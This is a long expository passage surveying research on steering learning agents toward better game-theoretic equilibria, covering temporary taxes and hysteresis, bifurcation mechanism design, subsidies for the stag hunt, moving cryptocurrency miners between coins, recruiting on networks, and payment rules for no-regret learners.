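This game also has an equilibrium in which each player picks its own favourite action two thirds of the time. The players often fail to coordinate, so each gets only 2/3 on average.

Wolpert and colleagues found paths on which both players gain at every step in a version of the game with the signs of all the payoffs reversed. Both players now lose when they match, so they want to choose different actions. If they pay equal taxes, let *p* be both the probability that Row takes the first action and the probability that Column takes the second. The equilibrium condition is again *T* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 3*p* − 2, and each player loses 3*p*(1 − *p*) on average.

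Suppose both players have a temperature of 0.2 and start at the middle solution, where *p* is 73% and each loses 0.59. As the steward raises both taxes to 38%, *p* increases to 88% and the loss falls to 0.32. The steward then lowers the taxes to where they began, and the players can continue along the upper solution until *p* is over 99% and each loses about 0.02. Both would agree to each small change. A player can benefit from a higher tax on itself because the other player expects it to behave differently and responds in a way that helps it.

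On other paths one player loses at first. In the original battle of the sexes, suppose both players have a temperature of 0.25, start near the poor equilibrium and get 0.70 each. The steward taxes only Column, raising the rate to about 77% and then removing the tax. Column's payoff before tax rises throughout, from 0.70 to 1.96. Row's payoff falls to 0.66 before climbing to 0.98. Wolpert and colleagues suggest compensating Row with a subsidy financed by a bond, which all the players repay at the end of the path. Row's loss here is never more than about 0.04 per round, so the bond could be small.

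Both paths are problematic because they begin at the middle solution, which is a threshold for most learners, not a place where they settle. A slight disturbance there would send them to one of the good equilibria without any tax, or off the steward's path. Wolpert and colleagues acknowledge that the starting region is unstable in many models of learning, but they expect other paths with the same kind of hysteresis to be stable throughout.

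The other difficulty is the tax itself. At the peak of the second path, Column earns 1.25 before tax but keeps only 0.29, so it needs compensation too. The reversed game avoids this only because all its payoffs are zero or negative, and a "tax" on a loss is a partial refund. Adding 2 to each of those payoffs wouldn't change how the players learn, but each player would then keep about 1.05 at the peak, down from 1.41 before the tax began.

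### Who should set the taxes

Wolpert and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing each small change in taxes, starting from the same point and limiting the size of every step:

- Under "anarchy", each player adjusts its own tax to raise its own payoff, assuming that the other player's tax stays the same.
- Under "socialism", a regulator makes the change that most increases the sum of the players' payoffs.
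- Under the "market", the players bargain over each change and agree on the one with the largest product of their gains.

The last of these is the product rule discussed earlier, with the present state as the fallback. To compare the procedures, the researchers added up both players' payoffs along each path, giving later payoffs less weight. Anarchy always did worst. The market did better than socialism only when near-term payoffs counted heavily. The published paper's introduction reverses this last comparison, but its results section agrees with the preprint, *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Harré and colleagues, 2010).

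The result comes from a few starting points in one small game, and the researchers call their models only illustrative. In all three procedures, the players or the regulator look just one step ahead, so they can miss a path on which someone loses at first but everyone ends up better off. Bargaining over a whole path could account for this, but it creates a commitment problem. The players' bargaining positions change along the way, so the path they would agree on partway through is generally not the rest of the original one. In the bond example, Column could refuse to repay once it was earning 1.96.

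Changing taxes gradually lets the regulator improve its estimate of each player's temperature along the way. But when a population is near the edge of a fold, a small accident can tip it into a different equilibrium. Wolpert and colleagues therefore suggest that a society might do well to stay away from such edges, even if that means a somewhat lower total payoff.

### Selecting an equilibrium by the order of the taxes

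Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2018) turned the idea into a procedure for reaching the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*. In their example, two players get 10 and 2 if both choose the first action, 5 and 4 if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. Both have a temperature of 1. The players begin near the second equilibrium, where the payoffs total 9, and the steward wants to move them to the first, where they total 12.

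The steward taxes the second player at 50% while it adjusts the first player's tax. The 50% tax raises the second player's temperature to 2. At the start, the first and second players take the first action 5% and 14% of the time, respectively. The steward raises the first player's tax to 80%, which leaves only one equilibrium, and then lowers it to zero. The first player now takes the first action 99.7% of the time. When the steward removes the second player's tax as well, that player takes the first action about 88% of the time.

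The second player's tax determines where the cycle leads. If the first player is taxed so heavily that it chooses at random, the second player prefers the second action, but with a tax that gives it a temperature of 2, it still takes the first action 38% of the time. As the first player's tax falls, that player favours the first action whenever its partner takes it more than a third of the time, so both move towards the first equilibrium. Without a tax, the second player would take the first action only 27% of the time, and the same cycle would end at the second equilibrium. The second player's tax must therefore be above about 31% for the cycle to lead to the first equilibrium. A steward can reach either equilibrium, but removing the second player's tax too early would keep the players from reaching the first.

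Yang and colleagues prove that such a procedure exists for every two-player, two-action coordination game in which exactly one of the pure equilibria (those without random choice) has the highest possible total payoff, with one exception. The procedure fails if each player would lose at least as much by being the only one to leave the worse equilibrium as by being the only one to leave the better one. This is true of the stag hunt, where a player loses 1 by leaving mutual hunting and 2 by leaving mutual gathering. Separate taxes are therefore no better than a uniform tax at getting the players to hunt.

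In *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) started with completely random play and followed the quantal response equilibrium as the noise fell to zero. They found that when the players' payoffs differ, this path need not lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In one version of their model, it led to the equilibrium with the larger sum of the square roots of the payoffs. Before taxing such a population, a steward would have to work out the path for the particular game and kind of noise.

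The goal of Yang and colleagues' procedure is to maximize the sum of payoffs, so the earlier objections to using the sum apply here too. In their example, the first player's equilibrium payoff rises from 5 to 10, while the second player's falls from 4 to 2. The second player would have good reason to object to a tax meant to make it give way.

They also describe taxes that produce a higher total than any ordinary equilibrium. In one game, the best equilibrium gives a total of about 1 and the best possible outcome gives 2. If the first player follows its incentives while the second chooses at random, the total is about 1.5. But the second player chooses at random only under a tax close to 100%, and the tax has to be permanent for the benefit to last.

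### Displacing a wasteful technology

Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, applied a temporary uniform tax to a large population that uses a wasteful technology. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people use it, and the wasteful one also costs its users an amount *γ* between 0 and 1. If a share *x* uses it, it beats the efficient one by

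2*x* − 1 − *γ*.

With *γ* = 1/3 this has the same threshold as the lock-in game, where the differences in payoff are 1.5 times as large.

The process has four phases. At first the population stays with the wasteful technology as the tax rises, though a growing minority tries the efficient one. The wasteful equilibrium then merges with the threshold. When the tax rises slightly further, both vanish and the population moves abruptly to the only equilibrium left. Finally the steward removes the tax, and the efficient technology takes over completely as exploration stops.

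In Leonardos and colleagues' example, the share using the wasteful technology drops from 69% to 15% in the abrupt phase. The equation gives these figures when *γ* is about 0.04, which means the efficient technology is only slightly better. In the lock-in game, the new technology has a larger advantage, which makes the drop larger, from 88% to 0.2%, and also reduces the temperature needed. In both cases, use of the old technology collapses while most people still use it, so the steward never has to persuade a majority.

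Two further theorems concern errors in the model. The first allows the payoff advantage to differ from the formula by a bounded amount that depends on the state of the population. The procedure still works, but the tax may have to be higher. In the lock-in game with a temperature of 0.16, an error of up to 0.1 in the payoff advantage would raise the necessary tax from about 50% to about 57%. The second covers network effects of any strength, provided that a technology's total value grows more than in proportion to its use. A temperature equal to half the highest payoff from full adoption is then always enough.

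The first theorem requires the error to be smaller than *γ*, which is also the efficient technology's advantage when the population is evenly split. An error that small can't change which equilibrium is risk-dominant. The model assumes that the efficient technology is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant, and the bound on the error preserves this assumption without testing it. A steward who is unsure whether the game resembles the lock-in game or the stag hunt therefore can't rely on the theorem.

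Leonardos and colleagues propose the method for cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin's proof-of-work system uses a lot of electricity, but each miner has a reason to stay with the largest network even if a less wasteful alternative exists. The researchers suggest a temporary tax on exchanges between all cryptocurrencies and ordinary money. Paying for one chosen action would require a government to favour one technology openly, which they consider hard to sustain politically, but this tax wouldn't. A temporary rise in electricity prices would also help, because it increases *γ*.

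But the neutrality is only formal, because a government that understands the model knows which technology will win. Miners might also respond in ways the model leaves out. If they expect the tax to end, they can keep their coins and exchange them later.

### What the interim phase costs

Yang and colleagues describe a temporary tax as a small burden on the designer, because the effort is finite. It may not be a small burden on the people who pay it. In the lock-in game, the average payoff before tax falls from about 1 to a low of 2/3 as the population switches from one technology to the other, because many pairs fail to match. The tax reduces payoffs further.

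A higher tax can cost the learners less in total. If the steward imposes the tax all at once on Q-learners with a temperature of 0.16 and a learning rate of 0.1, the tax must last until fewer than 72% of them use the old technology.

| Tax rate | Steps until the share reaches 72% | Total tax, in steps' worth of income |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | about 265 | about 135 |
| 60% | about 60 | about 37 |
| 80% | about 30 | about 23 |

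A 51% tax takes so long because it only just removes the old equilibrium. Learning is still very slow near where that equilibrium was, as it is near a threshold. A steward who stopped the 51% tax after 200 steps would have taken more than the 80% tax takes in total, without moving the learners to the new equilibrium.

The steward can also return the revenue in equal payments to everyone. Because these payments don't depend on the action taken, they don't change the difference in payoff between actions or, therefore, the effective temperature. The population then loses only the payoff it misses through mismatches. Without a refund, agents with an alternative outside the game may leave, since someone who keeps 20% of a payoff of 0.8 would accept almost any other offer.

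A short, heavy tax is easier to anticipate than one that changes slowly. Wolpert and colleagues recommend changing the tax very little at a time, with many rounds of play between changes, so that players don't base today's choice on tomorrow's tax. That would lengthen the interim phase and make an unrefunded tax expensive. A fast tax is better for simple learning programs, which don't look ahead. With people, the steward has to weigh the extra cost of a slow tax against the risk that they will wait out a fast one.

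### Whether agents respond as the model assumes

The method depends on agents whose temperature stays fixed in units of payoff, and many learners aren't like that. Under replicator dynamics the temperature is zero, and no tax below 100% can raise it, so a tax only slows learning. Exponential weights has the same property in the long run, because it adds up all past payoffs and a tax shrinks every one of them. Some programs rescale their rewards to a standard range before learning, which would cancel the tax. The tax also has no effect on a program that takes a random action in, say, 5% of rounds and the action with the highest payoff otherwise.

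*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the equation is only an approximation even for ordinary Q-learners, which update only their estimate for the action they took. In the stag hunt, hunters who once learned that gathering earns 4 may keep that estimate after a tax reduces their payoff from hunting. If the tax exceeds 20%, hunting earns less than 4 and gathering seems better, so they could begin to abandon hunting at a tax well below the 50% that the equation predicts. Other details of the algorithm can also matter. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) reports that in a two-state prisoner's dilemma, changing how gradually agents update their policies changed which equilibrium they reached.

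The assumption is harder to defend for people. Wolpert and colleagues derive the quantal response equilibrium as the prediction that assumes the least beyond an outside observer's limited information, not from a theory of how people think. To predict the effect of a tax, they must add an assumption about what stays fixed when payoffs change. They hold the player's rationality, the inverse of temperature, fixed, but say that infinitely many other choices are possible.

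Zhang reports that in laboratory games, estimated temperatures usually fell as people gained experience, and that the estimates varied considerably between experiments. If a population's temperature fell from 0.16 to 0.08 while the steward was preparing a 51% tax, that rate would no longer remove the old equilibrium, and the steward would need 75%. Zhang also cites a criticism by Philip Haile and colleagues that a quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of choices in any game unless the form of the noise is restricted. A good fit to past behaviour is therefore weak evidence about how people would respond to a new tax.

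Laboratory tests of hysteresis partly address this question, but a steward can also test the response to a tax directly. It could tax a small separate group at, say, 20% and then 40%, and compare the group's choices with the predicted shares. In the lock-in game, the model predicts that use of the old technology will fall from 99.8% to 99.3% at the lower rate and 96.7% at the higher one. Measuring such small differences reliably would take thousands of observations. If the shares didn't change, the steward would know before raising the tax further that these agents don't respond to it as the model assumes.

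## Paying for one choice until the population has moved

A temporary payment for hunting can turn gatherers into hunters if the steward can see who hunts, whereas a uniform tax can't. The cost depends on the size of the payment, who receives it and how the agents learn.

### Learners who copy success

Suppose 5% of a large population hunts, and the steward pays *s* to every hunter. The payment raises the advantage of hunting from 3*p* − 2 to 3*p* − 2 + *s*. At 5%, gathering is ahead by 1.85, so the subsidy has to be larger than that. Under replicator dynamics, the share of hunters then grows at the rate

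d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(3*p* − 2 + *s*).

At each moment the steward spends *sp* per member of the population. To get the total, we add this up over time until *p* reaches 2/3. Dividing by the speed of change cancels one factor of *p*, which leaves

cost = ∫ *s* d*p* / [(1 − *p*)(3*p* − 2 + *s*)] = *s*/(1 + *s*) × [ln 2.85 + ln(*s*/(*s* − 1.85))],

with *p* running from 0.05 to 2/3.

| Subsidy per hunter | Time to reach the threshold | Total cost per head |
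|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 6.4 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.14 |

Larger subsidies cost less in total. Part of any subsidy only cancels gathering's advantage over hunting, and the remainder moves the population. At the start, a subsidy of 2.05 leaves a remainder of 0.20, while a subsidy of 10 leaves 8.15. With the larger subsidy, the steward pays each hunter about five times as much, but hunting initially spreads about forty times as fast. However, no subsidy of this kind can bring the total cost below ln 2.85, or about 1.05.

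This calculation assumes that raising a large sum quickly is no harder than raising it slowly. *Node-Wise Dynamic Optimal Control for Evolutionary Games on General Multilayer Networks* (Aurachman and Punzo, 2026) instead assumes that the cost rises with the square of the incentive. For replicator dynamics in a prisoner's dilemma, the best incentive is then twice the current payoff gap. Applied to the stag hunt, the same reasoning gives a subsidy of 2(2 − 3*p*), which starts at 3.7 and falls as hunting spreads. With this subsidy, the population moves towards hunting exactly as fast as it would have moved away without it. That speed approaches zero near the threshold, so the steward would have to stop reducing the subsidy a little before the population gets there.

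### Agents who switch to the best reply

Now suppose the agents always know which action pays better, and those not yet taking it switch at a fixed rate of 1 per unit of time. While hunting is ahead, d*p*/d*t* = 1 − *p*, however large its lead. Paying more than is needed to put hunting ahead has no effect on speed. A flat subsidy of 2 costs

∫ 2*p* d*p*/(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.86,

and a subsidy that tapers as 2 − 3*p*, plus a trifle to break the tie, costs

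∫ (2 − 3*p*)*p* d*p*/(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.23,

over the same range of *p*. Both take about 1.05 units of time. A flat subsidy of 10 would take just as long and cost 4.31.

In *Facilitating adoption of Internet technologies and services with externalities via cost subsidization*, Weber (2014) derived a tapered schedule of this kind for services that become more valuable as more people join. Weber also considered lowering the subsidy in steps, because a provider may be unable to adjust its price continuously. In the stag hunt, a steward could pay just over 1.85 until 40% hunt and just over 0.8 from then on. This one-step schedule would cost about 0.46.

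The two kinds of agent need opposite subsidy schedules. If the steward paid replicator learners only 0.1 more than the current gap, they would take about 36 units of time to reach the threshold, and the subsidy would cost about 9.1 per head. It is therefore worth running a small trial first to see whether doubling the advantage of hunting roughly doubles the speed at which people switch. If it does, a large, short subsidy is better. If it makes no difference, the steward should pay only enough to keep hunting ahead.

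### When to stop

Once everyone hunts, each member earns 3 more per unit of time than before. The most expensive subsidy in the table costs 2.27 per head, which is less than each member gains in one unit of time. The subsidy also goes to the hunters, so the group as a whole doesn't lose the money.

With gains this large, it is worth continuing the subsidy a little past the threshold. Suppose the steward pays replicator learners a subsidy of 3. If it stops when 67% hunt, the population needs about 10 more units of time to reach 99%, because learning is slow near the threshold. Continuing until 70% hunt costs another 0.09 per head and saves about 3.5 units of time. Members each earn about 5.6 more over the whole transition, not counting the subsidy.

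The steward may get its money back. Above the threshold, the schedule 2 − 3*p* turns negative, so hunters could pay a fee and still do as well as gatherers. Weber found that a provider can profit this way. With best-reply agents in the stag hunt, the fees would cover the whole cost of the subsidy by the time 86% hunt. But a fee this high leaves hunting barely ahead, so a small error in setting it could send the population back to gathering.

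All of this requires the steward to know the threshold. *On Adaptive-Gain Control of Replicator Dynamics in Population Games* (Zino, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward that requires only a rough bound on it. The reward goes to people who take the wanted action and meet someone who doesn't. It grows while the unwanted action is more common than a chosen level, then fades to zero (in a prisoner's dilemma, it levels off instead). In the stag hunt, a steward sure that the threshold is below 80% could let the reward grow until 80% hunt. Zino and colleagues prove that replicator learners then reach the target from any start where at least a few people already take the wanted action. People who look ahead may put off taking that action until the reward has grown.

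Crossing a threshold is also not enough if people copy others because they take popularity as evidence of quality. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) considers a cascade, in which people ignore their own information and follow earlier choices. If a government subsidizes the correct action, later observers attribute those choices to the subsidy, so once the subsidy ends they have no reason to believe the action was correct. The proposed remedy is to set the subsidy so that people act on their own information again, and to keep it in place until enough of them have revealed what they know. This problem doesn't arise in the stag hunt, where having more hunters raises each hunter's payoff whatever their reasons for joining.

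The steward can also pay for the wrong choice. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) gives the example of nuclear power. Light water reactors were developed early largely because Hyman Rickover, a US Navy captain, preferred them. They came to dominate the field, although there is now evidence that two competing designs known at the time were better. Heijmans concludes that a planner who is unsure which outcome is best should subsidize moderately, since too aggressive a policy can cause coordination to fail.

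### Moving miners between coins

*Game of Coins* (Spiegelman, Keidar and Tennenholtz, 2018) studies agents who, unlike those discussed so far, would rather avoid a crowd than match one another. Cryptocurrency miners choose which coin to mine, and each coin divides a fixed reward among its miners in proportion to their computing power.

Suppose coin A pays 6 per round and coin B pays 5. There are two miners, a large one with power 2 and a small one with power 1. If the large miner is on B and the small one is on A, the large miner gets 5 and the small one gets 6. The large miner would get only two thirds of 6, or 4, by moving to A, so it stays. The reverse arrangement is also stable, and gives the large miner 6 and the small one 5.

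Spiegelman and colleagues first prove that miners who keep making moves that raise their own payoff must eventually stop, whatever the coins pay. A coin's rate is what it pays per unit of mining power. A miner moves only if the new coin's rate, after the miner joins, will be higher than the old coin's rate was before the move. The old coin's rate also rises, because fewer miners share its reward. So if we list the rates from lowest to highest, the first entry that changes always goes up. The list can therefore never return to an earlier state, and because there are only finitely many ways to arrange the miners among the coins, the moves must end.

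A steward can therefore raise some rewards, wait for the miners to settle, and change the rewards again. But it can't control who moves first or which equilibrium they settle into. Spiegelman and colleagues solve this by placing the miners in descending order of power. After stage *i*, the *i* largest miners are where the steward finally wants them, and all the smaller ones are on the same coin as miner *i*.

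In the first stage, the steward raises the reward of the largest miner's target coin until everyone mines it. Each later stage moves the remaining miners to the next coin, starting with the smallest. To move one of them, the steward sets the rewards so that every coin except the destination pays the same rate *R* per unit of power. The destination's reward becomes

*R* × (power already there + power of the anchor),

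where the anchor is the miner one place larger than the one the steward wants to move. The anchor would earn exactly *R* per unit of power by moving, which is what it earns already, so it stays. Larger miners would earn less than *R*. Only the chosen miner can gain by moving.

In the example, suppose the steward wants the large miner on A and the small one on B. It first raises A's reward to 18, which brings both miners to A. It then lowers the reward to 7.5. The large miner stays because it would get 5 on either coin, while the small one moves to B to raise its payoff from 2.5 to 5. The steward can then return A's reward to 6, and both miners stay where they are.

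With more miners, some of the smaller ones may go back after a move, but the miner that has just moved and all the larger ones stay where they are. The stage must end because the miners' positions can be written as a binary number that rises with every step. The number has one digit for each miner still to be placed, from largest to smallest, with 1 for a miner at the destination and 0 for any other. Each step turns the chosen miner's 0 into a 1 and can otherwise change only the digits to its right, so the number rises until every digit is 1.

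The number of steps is finite, so the cost is bounded, but the bound may be of little practical use. Under this argument, a stage with 20 miners to move could take over a million steps, and Spiegelman and colleagues leave the actual speed as an open question. The method is also not always the cheapest. In the example, raising A's reward once, from 6 to 9, would have drawn the large miner to A and then driven the small one to B.

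The same method works for a manipulator. The large miner could pay for the change and earn 1 more per round indefinitely, at the small miner's expense. Anyone can raise a coin's reward by paying high transaction fees or pushing up its exchange rate. In November 2017, a sharp change in the exchange rate between Bitcoin and its offshoot Bitcoin Cash drew many miners to Bitcoin Cash. Spiegelman and colleagues show that, under fairly broad conditions, every equilibrium has some miner who would earn more at a different one. Under the same conditions, all equilibria pay out the same total, so a steward concerned only with total welfare gains nothing by moving miners between them. Only the miners who would profit have a motive to use the method, and those who lost could pay to reverse the change.

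### Rewards that never drive anyone away

In the coin game, raising one reward can set off moves in several directions. Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi (2022), in *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations*, describe populations in which this can't happen. They call an agent coordinating if it becomes inclined towards a new choice only when another agent has just switched to it.

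Suppose such a population is at an equilibrium, and the steward rewards some of its members for hunting. Those for whom the reward is large enough switch to hunting first. The others then see only that more people hunt, which can attract them to hunting but not to anything else, so no one ever leaves hunting. The final state also doesn't depend on the order in which people reconsider, as long as everyone keeps getting chances to. A steward with a good model can therefore simulate a reward scheme once, in any order, and know where it will lead.

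Agents who choose the best reply to their neighbours satisfy the condition in both the stag hunt and the lock-in game. For agents who copy their highest-earning neighbour, the proof also requires that each choice earns the most when the partner makes the same choice. The lock-in game meets this requirement, but the stag hunt does not, because a gatherer gets 4 from a hunter and only 2 from another gatherer. Suppose a gatherer has three neighbours, one of whom hunts, and earns 8 in total. If the steward's rewards turn the other two into hunters, the gatherer earns 12. The rewards would then lead an imitating hunter next to it, whose best-paid hunting neighbour earns 10, to switch to gathering.

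The guarantee can also fail when there are three or more choices, even for best-reply agents. In an example from Sakhaei and colleagues, some of an agent's neighbours switch from the agent's current choice to another, and the agent responds by switching to a third.

### Whom to recruit first

When people interact only with their neighbours, the steward can save money by choosing whom to pay. In the stag hunt, a best-reply agent needs a reward just above

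2 − 3 × (share of its neighbours who hunt).

Each recruit lowers the payment needed to recruit its neighbours. Suppose one member is connected to ten others, who are connected only to it, and everyone starts out gathering. Each member's payoff is the average of its payoffs with each neighbour. If the steward pays the central member 2, that member hunts, the other ten follow without payment, and the central member then goes on hunting unpaid. If the steward starts with the outer members instead, it has to pay seven of them 2 each, or 14 in total, before the central member will join.

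Finding the best order for a large network would mean trying every possible sequence, so Sakhaei and colleagues propose a shortcut. At each step, the steward simulates paying each candidate, counts how many people would end up making the wanted choice, and picks the candidate who brings in the most people for the money. Riehl, Ramazi and Cao (2017), in *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks*, had tested a similar rule on agents who imitate their highest-earning neighbour. In 500 networks of 20 agents each, this rule needed an average reward of 0.064, compared with 0.063 for the optimum and 0.086 for choosing agents at random.

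These figures may understate the cost of rewarding well-connected people. Both papers add the reward to every game an agent plays but count it only once per agent in the total they minimize. If the central member in the example plays ten games per round and collects 2 in each, the steward pays 20 per round, so starting with seven outer members, for a total of 14, is cheaper.

With imitators, the steward must pay existing hunters enough to make them worth copying, because offering to pay a gatherer to hunt has no effect on someone who only copies others. If nobody hunts, no reward can start the shift, and the steward would first need a few committed members who hunt without being paid. Targeting also saved less money in larger networks of imitators, whereas Riehl and colleagues had found that it saved more in larger networks of best-reply agents.

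The order in which players are recruited can matter even when everyone interacts with everyone else. Heijmans describes a "divide and conquer" scheme from earlier work by Segal and by Bernstein and Winter. The steward ranks the players and offers each one just enough to make joining worthwhile if everyone ranked earlier joins and everyone ranked later does not. In a large stag hunt where nobody hunts yet, the first recruit gets 2, the one who completes the first half gets 0.5, and the last third get nothing. Once everyone hunts, the steward pays an average of 2/3 per player per round, compared with 2 if everyone had been promised the first recruit's rate. The scheme saves money by paying identical players different amounts, which those at the end of the ranking may resent.

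Heijmans's own solution pays identical players the same amount. It applies when each player has slightly inaccurate private information about the payoffs and has to reason about what the others will do. In the stag hunt, it pays each hunter slightly more than 1/2, which is how much more gathering earns than hunting when half the population hunts. A payment this small works only because each player can infer that it will also encourage the others. Learners who go by their own experience would not respond to it when only 5% hunt, because gathering would still earn them 1.35 more even with the payment for hunting.

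## Payments that shrink as the agents learn

The best subsidy in the last section depended on how the agents learn. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) found a payment rule that the steward can use without knowing this. They assume only that each agent's average regret shrinks to zero, where regret is calculated with the steward's payments included in the agent's earnings.

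### The steering problem

The same agents play a game for *T* rounds. In each round the steward sets the payment, zero or more, that each agent will get for each outcome. It sees how they play and may also give them advice. The steward knows the game and an upper limit on the agents' regret, but not how they choose their actions. It succeeds if the average payment per round and the distance between play and the target both go to zero as *T* grows.

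Zhang and colleagues call this distance the directness gap. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the absolute difference between how often the outcome occurred and how often it would occur at the target. In the stag hunt, the target might be that both agents always hunt. If both hunt in 90% of rounds, only one hunts in 6% and both gather in 4%, the gap is 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.20. For a target without randomness, the gap is always twice the share of rounds that miss it. Because the gap is an average over the whole run, a small gap doesn't prove that the agents are at the target in the final rounds.

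### The rule in the stag hunt

The steward promises a hunter a small bonus, *α*, if the partner also hunts, and 2 + *α* if the partner gathers. It pays gatherers nothing.

| Partner's action | Payoff from hunting | Payoff from gathering |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 5 + *α* | 4 |
| Gather | 2 + *α* | 2 |

Hunting is now better by at least *α* whatever the partner does. Each time an agent gathers, it adds at least *α* to its regret, so a no-regret learner can't gather often. As both agents come to hunt, the steward seldom pays the larger amount and usually pays only the bonus.

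Without the bonus, an agent with a gathering partner would earn 2 from either action, so two agents could gather forever without regret. Monderer and Tennenholtz avoided this problem by assuming that agents never use a dominated strategy, even when it ties with a better one against the partner's actual choice.

In the stag hunt, the steward doesn't need the bonus when both agents hunt, because hunting already yields 1 more than gathering. It could keep only the earlier promise of 3 to a hunter whose partner gathers, and hunting would yield exactly 1 more whatever the partner does. A bonus at the target equilibrium is necessary only if some agent would lose nothing by leaving that equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues include one so that the same rule works for every equilibrium in which no agent randomizes.

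### How quickly the payments shrink

Their theorem for one-shot games, in which each agent makes a single choice per round, uses payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. An agent that follows the target gets *α* if all the others do too, and 1 + *α* if anyone doesn't. The 1 covers the whole range of payoffs, so it is large enough in any game. Let *n* be the number of agents and *R*(*T*) the limit on each agent's regret, measured relative to the range of payoffs including payments. Then define

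*ε* = 4*nR*(*T*)/*T* and *α* = √*ε*.

If *T* is large enough that *α* is at most 1, neither the directness gap nor the average payment to any agent exceeds 2√*ε*.

Each departure from the target lowers an agent's payoff by at least *α*, and the agents' average regrets add up to at most *ε*, so there are at most *ε*/*α* departures per round on average. The gap is at most 2*ε*/*α*. The average payment is at most *α* + *ε*/*α*, where the first term is the bonus and the second compensates agents for others' departures. A larger bonus reduces departures but costs more, and setting *α* = √*ε* makes the limits on the gap and the average payment both equal to 2√*ε*.

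Many learning algorithms have regret that grows like √*T*. With two agents and *R*(*T*) = √*T*, *ε* is 8/√*T*. The table gives the resulting limits in stag-hunt payoffs and compares them with the promise of 3 and no standing bonus. Under that promise, payoffs and payments together span 8 points, so regret is at most 8√*T* points. Each round of gathering adds exactly 1 point of regret, so each agent gathers in at most 8√*T* rounds.

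| Rounds | Off target, general rule | Payment per agent per round, general rule | Off target, promise of 3 | Payment per agent per round, promise of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28% | 2.8 | 16% | 0.24 |
| 1 million | 8.9% | 0.89 | 1.6% | 0.024 |
| 100 million | 2.8% | 0.28 | 0.16% | 0.0024 |

All these figures are upper limits. Halving them takes 16 times as many rounds under the general rule, but only four times as many with the promise of 3. Hunting together earns each agent 3 more per round than gathering together, so over 10,000 rounds the general rule might cost almost as much as the agents gain.

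The compensation falls as the agents learn, but the bonus stays fixed during a run. The steward sets the bonus at the start based on the planned number of rounds, and a longer run allows a smaller bonus. For a million rounds, it is about 0.45 points per agent per round.

### Why a fixed total budget is not enough

A fixed budget would be enough for some learners. In a large population of replicator learners, the promise of 3 puts hunting ahead by 1, so the share of hunters *p* grows at the rate *p*(1 − *p*). The steward spends 3*p*(1 − *p*) per member, three times that rate. Because *p* can rise by at most 1, total spending cannot exceed 3 per member, even if the promise stands forever.

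Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total of payments is enough to steer every group of no-regret learners. Their argument also applies to the stag hunt. Suppose the steward has 1,000 points, and two agents both gather whenever doing so is an equilibrium of the game with the current round's payments included. To remove that equilibrium, the steward must promise one agent more than 2 points for hunting alone. Whenever it does, that agent hunts, the other gathers, and the steward has to pay. The points run out after fewer than 500 such rounds, and both agents gather from then on.

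These agents still count as no-regret learners. The rounds in which both gather add nothing to their regret, because neither could have gained by changing alone. The other rounds add at most a fixed amount, which becomes negligible when averaged over a long enough run. (In the full proof, the agents begin with a period in which they add no regret at all, so that they stay within the limit throughout.)

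Such agents act as if they had agreed to exhaust the steward's budget. That would be odd for ordinary learning programs, but a steward who assumes only low regret can't rule it out. Its total spending must therefore be able to grow with the length of the run, although more slowly than the number of rounds. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* reports a related result for very large populations. Total payments there exceed those of a scheme that merely makes the target an equilibrium, and the excess also grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

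### Games with several moves

In a game with several moves, an agent's strategy is a plan for every situation it might face, including many that never arise. If the steward can see the whole plan, it can pay each agent a bonus for following the target and adjust that agent's payoff to what it would have been if all the others had followed the target. A further payment keeps the total from being negative. Zhang and colleagues show that the gap and the average payment then shrink at the same rate as in one-shot games, and no single payment exceeds 3 on the 0-to-1 scale. However, the limits on the gap and the average payment grow in proportion to the number of ways the game can end.

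More often the steward sees only the path of play, meaning the moves that the agents actually made. It can then pay only for what happened, and this may require much larger promises. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a stag hunt for *n* agents, who can't tell which of two situations they are in:

- With probability *n*/(*n* + 1), one agent chosen at random decides alone. It gets 1/2 for taking a hare and 0 for hunting stag.
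- Otherwise the agents choose in turn, starting from a random one. If anyone takes a hare, the game ends and all get 0. If all hunt stag, each gets 1.

The best equilibrium is for everyone to hunt stag, but everyone taking hares is also an equilibrium. To move an agent away from taking hares, the steward must make up an average loss of 1/2 × 1/(*n* + 1) per round. It could pay 1/2 to an agent that hunts stag when deciding alone, but agents decide alone just as often at the target, where everyone hunts stag, so the payments would never shrink. The steward could otherwise pay only when an agent starts the joint hunt and the next one takes a hare. This never happens at the target, but even when everyone else takes hares, it happens in only one of every *n*(*n* + 1) rounds, so the payment must be more than *n*/2. With 100 agents, that is more than 50 times the largest payoff in the game, so no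 fixed cap on single payments can work for games of every size.

The solution is to let the large promised payment, *P*, grow with the length of the run, *T*. If all agents have followed the target along the path of play, each gets a small bonus *α*. If any agent has deviated, each agent that has followed the target gets *P*. With regret of √*T*, *P* grows in proportion to *T*^(1/8), while the average payment falls as *T*^(−1/8) and the gap as *T*^(−1/4). The proof is harder than before because following the target may not be an agent's best choice until the others mostly follow it too.

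The guarantee is too weak to be much use in practice. In a game with only ten possible endings, it applies only after about 655 million rounds, and even then it allows average payments of twice the largest payoff. Zhang and colleagues did not try to improve such constants, and the rule did much better in their experiments than the guarantee suggests. They tested it on a three-player form of poker, a bargaining game between a smuggler and a sheriff, a version of Battleship, and a game about two competing drivers. In most cases, a fixed *P* of 8 or less brought the learners exactly to the target in a finite number of rounds. A larger *P* brought them there faster but led to larger payments.

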